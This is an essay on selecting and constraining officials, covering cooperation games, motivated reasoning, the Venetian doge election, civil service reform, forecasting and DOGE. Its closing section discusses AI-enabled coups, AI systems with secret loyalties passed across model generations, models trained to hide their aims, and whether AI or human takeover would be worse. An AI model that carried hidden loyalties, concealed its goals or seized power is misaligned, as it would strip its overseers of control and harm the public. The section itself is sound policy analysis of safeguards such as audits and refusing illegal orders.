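Institutions also depend on people keeping to arrangements they could profit from breaking. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn less if both betray than if both cooperate. Two players who cooperated earned 48 points each, and two who betrayed each other earned 25 each. A player who betrayed a cooperating partner earned 50 and left the partner with 12. After every round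 there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

Against a partner who never forgives, betrayal brings a small gain at first but a larger loss later. A player who always cooperates can expect 192 points (4 × 48). A player who betrays in the first round earns 2 extra points in that round but can expect only 125 in total (50 + 3 × 25).

The experiments involved 792 students at the University of Warwick, though not all of them played this version. In some sessions, everyone had scored above the median on a reasoning test, and in others everyone had scored below it. The students didn't know how they had been grouped. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first, but by the end the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%.

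The high and low scorers differed when a player could gain points immediately by breaking a successful arrangement but would lose more later. In two other games, where breaking the arrangement lost points immediately, the two groups did about equally well. The high scorers were not simply nicer, since they gave the same reasons for cooperating as the low scorers, and cooperation was low in nearly all sessions of both groups when the chance of another round fell to 50%.

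Proto and colleagues attribute much of the gap to lapses. Low scorers were more likely to betray a partner straight after a round in which both had cooperated, as if they had forgotten their strategy. Small differences in lapse rates add up quickly. If each player lapses 2% of the time, two players have an 85% chance of playing four rounds without a betrayal. At 10%, the chance is 43%.

Few institutions can sort people neatly by intelligence, so *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared sessions that separated players by intelligence score with sessions that mixed them, using 214 people in Heidelberg. The mixed groups cooperated more overall. Players with lower scores gained a lot from the mixing because they learned to cooperate from the others. Players with higher scores lost a little, at least in the first half of a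 session, and became less forgiving of betrayals.

The benefit may shrink if people know how intelligent the others are. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues' *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, telling players each other's test results reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. The same might happen in a cabinet whose members openly rank each other by intellect.

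In all these games, most players were students playing for small sums. The results also concern cooperation among the players, which may be bad for everyone else. Members of a cartel or a military junta also have to resist the temptation to betray each other, so intelligence could make those groups last longer too.

### Numeracy and political loyalty

Officials often have to read evidence that bears on their own politics. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2013) tested whether skill with numbers helps people do this fairly. The researchers showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results, which in one version came from a trial of a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, and of the 128 who did not, 107 got better. Comparing 223 with 107 makes the cream look good, but only 75% of its users improved, compared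 with 84% of the others. Another version reversed the labels, so that the same numbers favoured the cream.

Numerate people were better at finding the right answer about the cream. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it favoured their political side than when it contradicted it. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

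Kahan and colleagues argue that numerate people use their skill selectively. In this task, the answer that first seems right is wrong. People who like that answer can accept it without checking, while people who dislike it have a reason to look again, and the more numerate among them are more likely to find the mistake. If this is right, adding cleverer members to a divided committee could deepen its disagreements.

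But the evidence that numeracy widens the gap was never very strong. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of about 16 points either way. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a large replication, having registered their analysis in advance. People did read data in their own side's favour, but numeracy made no difference to this in some comparisons and mattered only at the very highest levels in others. The team concluded that the evidence for numeracy's effect was weaker than people had thought. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent Americans.

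Even a solid pattern would not prove that party loyalty caused it. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and Rand point out that Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about gun control as well as in which side they want to win. Someone who measures a table and gets a length of 17 metres will sensibly measure again. A numerate person who thinks that gun bans work may likewise recheck figures that seem to show the opposite. In three studies published in 2021, Tappin and his colleagues measured people's factual beliefs beforehand and separated the influence of those beliefs from that of party. Party had an effect of its own, but it was no larger among more sophisticated people. The influence of prior beliefs did grow with sophistication, fairly consistently.

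The right remedy for an institution depends on what distorts how its officials read evidence. If the cause is party loyalty, it may help to hide which party's policy a table concerns. If the cause is prior beliefs, officials need to know where those beliefs came from and whether they were ever well founded. In either case, a clever official who starts with a false belief may defend it more effectively than a less clever one.

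Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied myside bias, the wider habit of favouring one's own side. In one experiment they told American university students about a car that was eight times as likely as an ordinary family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with high scores on the SAT, a university admissions test that correlates strongly with intelligence, showed as much of this bias as students with low scores.

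Several other biases do weaken with intelligence. For example, more intelligent people are better at judging whether an argument is logically valid when they disagree with its conclusion, provided the instructions tell them to set their beliefs aside. Stanovich's explanation is that ability helps people override a first reaction once they see that they should. In the car experiment, each student read about only one car, and nothing prompted them to imagine the nationalities reversed.

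The research on partisanship therefore suggests that intelligence neither reliably makes people more partisan nor protects them from partisanship.

### Politicians and very intelligent leaders

Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) found that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to common errors in decision-making, even though politicians have practice and, at least in Sweden and Finland, higher test scores than the public. The study used the kinds of problems that psychologists give to students. The politicians were more inclined than citizens to keep putting money into a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it, and to favour a policy when told that it was the existing one. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the problem described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost.

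Sheffer and colleagues did not test anyone's intelligence, so their results show only that whatever advantages these politicians had did not protect them. Politics may also teach such habits. Ministers have a reason to finish a half-built railway, because they can then open it, whereas cancelling it means admitting to wasting money. Someone used to that pressure might answer a hypothetical question the same way, even though nobody will hold them to account for the answer.

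More information does not necessarily improve decisions. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to compare providers of public services using figures such as user satisfaction. The task was simple when the providers had neutral names, but when the names revealed that one was public and the other private, many politicians misread the figures in favour of the kind they preferred. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias, but the politicians' prior attitudes had more influence when they saw more evidence. Briefing papers that only add more findings may therefore do little to help a council that is already divided.

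People may also fail to recognise very intelligent leaders as good leaders. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers in multinational companies and asked people who worked with them to rate how they led. Ratings rose with the manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. A theory Simonton proposed in 1985 predicted nearly the same peak. According to the theory, followers respond best to a leader about 1.2 SDs above the group's average, because they find it harder to understand and identify with someone much further ahead. The ideal leader would score about 118 in a group with an average IQ of 100, and about 133 in a group of researchers who average 115.

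These ratings cover how managers seemed to behave, such as whether they inspired people and set clear strategies, so they do not show that managers with an IQ of 135 made worse decisions. Few people score that high, so the study is also weak evidence on how steeply ratings fall beyond the peak. But if voters and party colleagues react as these co-workers did, the most intelligent candidates will often lose to people who are clever but less intelligent than they are. The average Swedish member of parliament has an IQ of about 113, which is close to the theory's optimum for leading the general public.

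### Which decisions benefit

Intelligence helps most when a problem has an answer that people will recognise once someone finds it. It also helps people follow a plan whose rewards come later, as in the repeated games. A treasury forecasting tax revenue or a health ministry scheduling a vaccination campaign should benefit from hiring able people for both reasons. Intelligence does much less to help people question their own beliefs or notice that they are favouring their own side. Decisions to start or continue a war depend heavily on doing both, which fits what happened when very able American officials managed the Vietnam War.

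Most large decisions involve both calculation and judgement. When a new railway is planned, better engineers will estimate the cost of a tunnel more accurately. Deciding whether to abandon the tunnel after costs have doubled requires the kind of judgement on which the politicians in Sheffer's study did worse than citizens. Abler engineers would improve the estimate but might not change the decision about whether to abandon the tunnel.

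Much of this rests on comparing studies that used different people and different tasks. Nobody seems to have given the same politicians an intelligence test, a problem with a checkable answer and a table of results that contradicts their party's policy. To separate prior belief from party loyalty, researchers would need to ask the politicians beforehand what they believed about the policy, as Tappin and his co-authors did. They would also need about four times as many people as Kahan and colleagues had, or roughly 4,400, to halve the margin of error in that comparison. Most national parliaments have fewer members than that, but Sweden and Finland each have more local councillors.

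Researchers could also get evidence from real decisions by repeating Meriläinen's study of close council elections in Finland, using the army's reasoning scores instead of earning power. If councils where a high scorer narrowly won a seat then balanced their budgets more often, but were just as slow as other councils to close a failing project, the division between the two kinds of decision would hold outside the laboratory.

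## Can designed procedures do better?

Clever people do not reliably question their own side or abandon failing projects, so an institution that wants better decisions may have to change its procedures as well as its staff. Some procedures determine who gets a post, and others determine how its holder makes decisions. Researchers have mostly tested both kinds in offices well below the top. One of the longest records of such procedures for a head of state comes from Venice.

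### How Venice chose its doge

The doge led the Venetian republic and served for life. A popular assembly chose him until 1172, when the doge was assassinated and the Great Council, an assembly of noblemen, took over the election. At first the Council appointed eleven electors. From 1178 it named four men, who chose forty electors. The forty tied in 1229, so Venice added a forty-first. In 1268 it added lotteries, and it kept the resulting ten-round procedure until the republic fell in 1797. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) describes each round.

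| Round | What happened | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lottery picked 30 Council members | – |
| 2 | A lottery cut the 30 to 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | A lottery cut the 40 to 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | A lottery cut the 25 to 9 | – |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | A lottery cut the 45 to 11 | – |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
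| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

The lotteries made bribery harder because nobody could tell in advance who would be among the final 41. The votes kept the result from being pure chance. Their high thresholds stopped a few small factions from combining to outvote the largest one (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007, *Electing the Doge of Venice*). No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him. The electors lived in a sealed wing of the palace until they had finished, and campaigning was a crime. The first two rounds, which look redundant, probably had a purpose too, since 30 balls are easier to mix properly in an urn than 480.

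Suppose someone has bribed 60% of the Council, and everyone else unites behind a rival. The briber's candidate would be certain to win a simple majority vote. Under the Venetian procedure, the lotteries would reduce his chance to about two in three, according to Mowbray and Gollmann's formula. But they would also give him about a 12% chance if only a quarter of the Council had been bribed, compared with none under majority rule.

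Venice's stability may owe as much to limits on the doge's office as to the way the city chose him. In 75 elections after 1268, only two doges came from the same family as their predecessor, compared with seven of the 43 earlier doges, six of whom were sons who followed their fathers. But Venice had already solved the problem of family succession in the eleventh century, when it stopped doges from appointing a co-ruler who would succeed them. The law also tightly limited what a doge could do, and he had to pay state expenses out of his own pocket. Electors seem to have preferred old men, too, and doges served about 7 years on average after 1268, compared with 11 before.

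The procedure also did not help people outside the Council. The 75 doges had only 44 surnames, and over a third came from thirteen of the families that Venetians regarded as the city's founders.

An elaborate design does not guarantee fairness either. In 1528, the republic of Genoa reorganised its nobles into 28 groups and adopted a complicated mix of votes and lotteries meant to represent every group equally. In *Much ado about nothing*, Molinari simulated the procedure and found it so biased that it could not have brought the nobles together.

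### Lotteries among qualified candidates

The University of Basel used a simpler mixture in the eighteenth century, when powerful families were securing professorships for their own candidates. Under a 1718 law, the professors drew up a shortlist of up to three qualified people, and a lottery chose one of them.

Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested this idea on 864 students in Zurich. The students took a general knowledge quiz in groups of six. In some groups the top scorer became leader, in others a lottery picked the leader from the top three, and in the rest it picked from all six. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide money. An equal split gave everyone 210 units, and the suggested split gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. The two selfish options gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, or the leader 370 and the others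 10 each.

Berger and colleagues expected overconfident people, meaning those who overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, to act more selfishly as leaders if they were chosen by contest than by lottery. Winning a contest would confirm their high opinion of themselves, while being chosen by lottery would remind them that they had been lucky. The table shows how many leaders chose a selfish split. The last two columns are calculated from the study's overall rates.

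| How the leader was chosen | Overconfident leaders | Other leaders | All leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Under the shortlist lottery, overconfident leaders were selfish far less often but other leaders were selfish more often, so overall selfishness hardly changed. Berger and colleagues have no explanation for the increase among the other leaders. A lottery might still help where most candidates are overconfident. If four in five were, the same rates would make 35% of leaders selfish after a contest and 18% after a shortlist lottery. But these rates come from small groups of students who led for a few minutes. The lottery also selected less competent leaders. Top scorers answered about seven more questions correctly than the people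 they led, while leaders drawn from the top three answered about three and a half more.

The case for lotteries is stronger when the alternative is to choose leaders for their confidence. Buechel and Klößner (2019), in *The strength of weak leaders*, found that teams with randomly chosen leaders did better at a guessing task than teams led by their most self-confident member. Similarly, volunteer managers in the Essex experiment did no better than managers chosen by lottery. Brian Klaas thinks lotteries are impractical for high office but would use them to choose advisory boards, and leaders who rejected a board's advice would have to explain why. Kling objects that randomly chosen citizens have their own biases, such as naive ideas about economics.

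### Replacing patronage with rules

Most governments that wanted better officials have tried to limit favouritism. Until 1930, the British minister in charge of the colonies could appoint governors at will. The economist Guo Xu collected records on every governor from 1854 to 1966 (*The costs of public sector patronage*, Microeconomic Insights). Governors who shared ancestors, a school or a university with the minister received posts that paid 10% more.

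They also performed worse. Governors served six-year terms, and ministers often changed in the middle of one, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony under ministers with and without such ties. Governors raised 4% less revenue a year while connected, mainly because they gave more tax exemptions to rich settlers. Since the comparison involves the same people, the drop came from a change in their behaviour rather than from bad selection. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. Revenue was the Colonial Office's own measure of success, though, and higher revenue did not necessarily make the colonies' inhabitants better off.

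The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced competitive examinations for some US federal jobs. In the customs service, it covered districts with at least 50 employees. In *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, Moreira and Pérez (2021) compared these districts with smaller ones before and after the reform. New recruits to the jobs that required an exam were 9 percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation before, and staff turnover fell by 27%. But the districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent.

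One likely reason is that the act exempted the lowest-paid jobs and the heads of the districts. Managers could still hire whomever they liked for the exempt jobs, whose share of the workforce nearly doubled. District heads, who seem to have affected results, still got their posts through politics.

The same act had better results in the post office. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied its spread from 23 cities to nearly 600 and found that delivery errors fell by 15 to 20%. The reform did not noticeably change the kind of people the post office hired. Errors fell most in election years, when politicians had previously replaced many postal workers with their own supporters. Protecting workers from politicians therefore seems to have mattered more than the exams. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the act covered only eleven customs districts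 and the customs study's margin of error is wide enough to include an improvement as large as the post office's.

From 2004, Chile gradually opened senior public posts, including those of hospital chief executives, to competition and raised the pay. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, found that deaths in public hospitals fell by about 8% once a hospital chose its chief executive this way. Before the reform, 2.6% of patients had died, so this meant about two fewer deaths per thousand patients. Nearly all the earlier chief executives were doctors, and the reform mostly replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had some. Hospitals that reappointed their existing head did not improve, which suggests that the gains came from better selection rather than harder work. But the new heads earned about 25% more, and Muñoz and Otero could not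 tell how much of the improvement came from open competition and how much from better pay attracting better applicants.

Reforms like these often disappoint. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Moreira and Pérez report that an independent agency rated only 42% of 71 World Bank-funded civil service reforms successful.

### Pay and recruitment appeals

Persson's model predicts that higher pay attracts abler but less public-spirited people. A Mexican programme tested this by offering the same government job at 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others, chosen at random. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, found that the higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQs, more suitable personalities and at least as much inclination towards public service. More people also accepted the job at the higher wage. This is better evidence than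 the Danish students' choices between imaginary salaries, although applicants may have exaggerated their public spirit to get the job.

How recruiters describe a post also matters. *Motivating Political Candidacy and Performance* (Gulzar and Khan, 2018) reports that encouraging randomly chosen villagers in Pakistan to stand for their local council was alone enough to make them five times as likely to run. Some villagers heard that office would let them help other people, and some heard that it would bring them respect and status. *Good Politicians*, a later version of the paper, reports that the message about helping people made villagers more likely to run and to win. A year later, spending in the villages where it was used was closer to what residents wanted. The message made a difference only when people heard it in public, so candidates may have cared about how their reasons for running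 would look to their neighbours.

By contrast, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee) reports an experiment in Zambia in which advertising a new health job as a career attracted more skilled and ambitious people than advertising it as a way to do good. Village council seats offer few career prospects, which may explain the difference. Changing the appeal costs almost nothing, so a government could test several before choosing one.

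### Forecasts with a score

Procedures can also change how people decide once they are in office, and the best evidence comes from forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency that serves American intelligence agencies ran a tournament in which teams gave probabilities for hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won.

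The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8²) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The phrase "highly probable" in the Iraq assessments can't be scored this way because it doesn't give a numerical probability.

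The project recruited thousands of volunteers and gave some of them up to an hour of training. They learned, for example, to start by asking how often similar events had happened before. The training improved their accuracy by 6 to 11% over a year, according to Welton Chang and colleagues (2016). Other volunteers worked in teams and questioned each other's reasoning. Each year the project grouped the most accurate 2% of volunteers, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

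A formula then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and usually moving the average further from 50%. To see why, suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and two people with separate evidence each put it at 70%. Each person's evidence alone makes the odds 7 to 3, so together they make the odds 49 to 9, or about 84%. If both people had read the same report, the answer should stay at 70%. The right adjustment therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share.

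Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat the average forecast of a comparison group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. The project's best formula also beat a betting market among intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30%, a result people often describe as superforecasters beating analysts. When the project's volunteers used a similar market, they did about as well as the analysts. That is impressive for people without access to secrets, but the formula deserves much of the credit for the 30%. Most of the questions had clear answers within about a year, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

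Governments have been slow to adopt the method. The American agencies closed their internal market in 2020 after ten years. That same year, the British government opened Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for officials. *The Economist* reported in 2021 that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts there. This is evidence of interest, but not that the forecasts changed any minister's decisions. AI systems can now make such forecasts at lower cost, but that will not help if officials have no reason to use them.

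### Whether officials act on evidence

Officials sometimes act on good evidence when somebody shows it to them. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and two co-authors ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Many officials were willing to pay to learn the results of research, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. In one experiment, randomly chosen mayors attended a short session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Over a year later, their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters.

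Institutions often fail to adopt tested improvements, even in cases as easy as reminder letters, which are cheap and simple and bring in money. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run to improve their letters and messages to residents. The cities later adopted the new wording in only 27% of cases, and stronger results made little difference. Adoption depended on whether the city already sent that letter. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing messages, but only 12% of messages created for the trial. A new letter needs a budget and someone whose job is to send it, which an existing letter already has.

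### The Department of Government Efficiency

Some reformers conclude that only outsiders can overcome such inertia. On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, and set it to close on 4 July 2026. Elon Musk, who led the effort, brought in engineers and executives from technology companies, many of them young and without government experience. Musk had spoken of cutting federal spending by $2 trillion, and later by $1 trillion.

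DOGE's defenders could point to real problems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, put improper payments at $162 billion in the 2024 financial year. Federal workers still processed retirement papers by hand in a former limestone mine. Defenders argued that previous reformers had consulted for years and changed little, so speed was worth some mistakes. By October 2025, DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $214 billion.

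Critics replied that DOGE was assessing its own results. An early list of its savings recorded an $8 million contract as $8 billion, and reporters who checked later entries found many more errors. Treasury figures show that federal spending rose from about $6.8 trillion in 2024 to $7.0 trillion in 2025. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the money goes to pensions, health care and interest, which DOGE could hardly cut.

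DOGE had a much clearer effect on the workforce. Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, said that about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and 68,000 joined. Some agencies had to call back people they had just dismissed, including staff who oversee nuclear weapons. The outsiders could see from the records what a job cost but not always what its holder knew, the weakness that Hayek and James Scott described. DOGE also helped dismantle the main American aid agency. A study in *The Lancet* (2025) projected that the aid cuts could lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if they continued.

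Musk left at the end of May 2025. In November, Kupor told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, eight months before it was scheduled to close. Fewer people now work for the government, but efficiency also depends on how much work they get done. DOGE did not choose a way to measure that in advance or leave some offices unchanged for comparison, so its figures cannot show whether government became more efficient.

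### Gaming and who writes the rules

People adapt to any procedure that affects them. In the election of 1423, Francesco Foscari had 17 votes in the ninth ballot and won with 26 in the tenth. Rivals claimed that his supporters had pretended to back a candidate nobody wanted, frightened opponents into voting for Foscari, and then switched to him themselves. From 1328, the boy who drew the lots in Venice was the first one an official met after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him to wait outside. The customs managers who filled exempt jobs did something similar, but legally.

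The people who write the rules can also protect themselves. Venice's noblemen designed an election that stopped them from dominating each other, but only noblemen could take part. Congress introduced exams for customs clerks and left the top jobs to politicians.

On this evidence, the reforms that worked best took a specific power away from someone who was misusing it, such as the power to replace postal workers after an election. They applied to the people whose decisions mattered most, as in Chile's hospitals. People other than the reformers could count the results, such as lost letters or deaths. Chile and the post office introduced their reforms in stages, so researchers could compare places that had changed with those that had not.

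In each case, powerful people also had to accept a loss. British ministers gave up the right to appoint their friends, and American politicians gave up control of thousands of jobs they had used to reward supporters. Others could put pressure on them because they needed votes, taxes or the cooperation of other politicians, whereas a ruler who needed none of these could refuse.

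## What advanced AI changes about who holds power

Every ruler so far has needed other people. Dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to run the country and workers to fund it, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work for whoever controls the AI. In selectorate theory's terms, a leader's winning coalition, the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power, could shrink to almost nobody.

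That would be a large change, because power is still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. Forethought's argument about coups, published in April 2025, depends on AI becoming far more capable than anything available then. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

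### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Suppose a coup needs the help of twenty officers, and each has a one in ten chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is about 12%. If obedient machines do the work of fifteen of them, the chance that the other five go along is 59%. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, so the machines would not have to replace a whole army.

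Forethought describes three developments that would make coups easier: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

Robot soldiers could end up openly obeying a head of state without anyone planning a coup. An army that fears a rival might hurry to buy them, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, might insist that they follow his orders. The developers might then train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. A better rule is hard to write because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires.

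An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its owner while serving someone else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company whose AI systems already do most of the research. The executive could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on to the next, until one was running military equipment. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 the deception was still crude and easy to discover.

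Access to the most advanced AI could become exclusive because fewer companies can afford to build it, and because a company whose AI does its research no longer needs to give many employees access. Someone with sole use of such a system could get help with winning elections, hacking military equipment or secretly building weapons. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (June 2026) put the leading companies within a few months of each other but worried that one might pull far ahead if AI began to speed up AI research.

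AI can also help people resist. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that it gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but argue that it helps citizens organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, see inherent weaknesses in AI as a tool of repression. One likely weakness is that frightened people hide their opinions, so a system that learns from what they say in public may miss real discontent. These arguments apply mainly to AI that both sides can use, and are less reassuring if one side has far better AI or no longer needs the citizens' work.

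### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought wants AI companies and governments to agree now on what AI may do for its users. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI. Independent auditors would check them for hidden aims, and security rules would apply even to senior executives. Several groups, including legislators, would have access to the most capable systems, and nobody would command enough military AI to stage a coup alone.

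A rule that makes an AI system reliably refuse illegal orders could protect a country from a coup better than soldiers' consciences do. Human officers decide individually, while thousands of copies of one system will tend to make the same choice, so a plotter would get no help from any of them. For the same reason, a flaw in the system may lead all the copies to join the coup.

Forethought advises armies to use AI from several companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any one company's system has a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that someone secretly controls the whole force. With three independent suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%. Using three suppliers is safer only if the two loyal parts of the army would stop the third.

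A leader who wants more power has a reason to remove such safeguards. Forethought replies that a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their own access. It also argues that many people who might seize power would do so only if an easy opportunity arose, so it helps not to create one. This last argument doesn't apply to someone like Stalin, who spent years building up his control over the party.

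### Which leaders are most likely to seize power

In nonplus's estimate, there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, and more than half of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or that the elected head of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that depend on a company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government is well placed to notice the company's growing power and could step in.

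These estimates are one person's judgements, with wide ranges, and they come partly from a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. Someone who sees only a 50% chance that superintelligence will arrive this century and obey its controllers would put the risk from these routes at 11 or 12%.

If nonplus is right about the routes to power, the best evidence on selection comes from the wrong kind of political system. It comes from Sweden, a democracy where parties watch their politicians for years, and it doesn't show who comes to power in an autocracy. Autocrats also seem to affect their countries' growth more than democratic leaders do, and the abilities of European monarchs seem to have mattered most where no parliament limited them.

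Callous people could be overrepresented among those who try to seize power even if they are hardly more likely than others to reach high office, because only some of the leaders who could seize power would try. A correlation of 0.07 between callousness and rank would raise the share of callous people from 2% of the population to about 3% of leaders. If callous leaders were also five times as likely as others to try to seize power when they could, they would make up about 13% of those who tried. If they were ten times as likely, they would make up about 24%. Nobody has measured how much more willing callous leaders are to seize power, and this difference could matter far more than any bias in promotion.

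Selecting rulers for decency would not solve every problem. *The value of moral diversity* points out that concentrated power probably means fewer value systems shape the future, and that even a kind ruler could make a moral blind spot permanent.

### Fanatics

Some of the most dangerous rulers may not be callous in the ordinary sense. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and co-authors, describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. A fanatic can be honest with friends and ready to die for the cause. Screening for narcissism or psychopathy might miss such a person, although Althaus and his co-authors think the leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists.

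They count 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each, and judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst. By their classification, fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period and democracies for less than 3%, though they admit many of the classifications are debatable. Leaders also have a reason to present a war for territory or power as a sacred cause, so it is hard to tell how many of these killings would have happened without the ideology.

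Althaus and co-authors also surveyed 1,084 people in at least six countries. They asked whether we should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11 and 14% of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, chose "forever" again when asked separately how long evil people should suffer, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25% did. With fewer than 200 people per country on average, each figure could easily be wrong by five points. Agreeing with a survey question also has no consequences, and many who agreed might be horrified to see it happen. But a ruler with advanced AI could act on such a wish, and AI that did exactly as it was told would not prevent it.

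Fanatics have trouble building broad coalitions, which has helped keep them out of power. AI that replaced human supporters would remove that disadvantage. It would also make a devoted mass following, one of their strengths, less valuable, because a ruler with obedient machines has less need for people willing to die for the cause, so the overall effect on fanatics' chances is unclear. A fanatic who did win would be harder to remove, since followers who stopped believing could no longer bring down the regime by deserting it.

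### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

AI systems might also seize power for themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-enabled coups* that this danger has almost the same structure as a human takeover using AI. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. Davidson argues in Forethought's note on human takeover that this might be worse than a takeover by AI.

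Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. But developers train AI to be honest and kind, and can monitor its behavior far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's. Davidson therefore expects AI of roughly human ability to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Humans are also more likely to be sadistic or vengeful, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no particular wish to hurt anyone.

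However, the comparison should cover only the people and AI systems that would actually take over. Suppose we score how good someone's values are, so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. AI might average 1, but with a standard deviation of 3 because we know so little about what it will want. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. In this example, the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the humans who do, even though AI has better values on average.

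Davidson thinks that a cut-off like this exaggerates the problem, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts rules and human control, and less on how good its aims are. If accepting control were unrelated to having good aims, AI systems that took over would still average 1. By contrast, he expects that most humans willing to take over would have strong dark traits. He leans towards AI, but calls the note rough and admits that much future training may reward AI for finishing tasks, not for being kind.

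Several people who replied to the note gave that admission more weight. They argued that AI trained to succeed at tasks often learns goals its developers never intended, and that an AI with unpredictable goals is much more likely than a dictator to wipe out humanity, since hardly any competent person wants human extinction. One reader thought that Davidson's own arguments, taken together, showed that human takeover would be better than AI takeover, though with much uncertainty.

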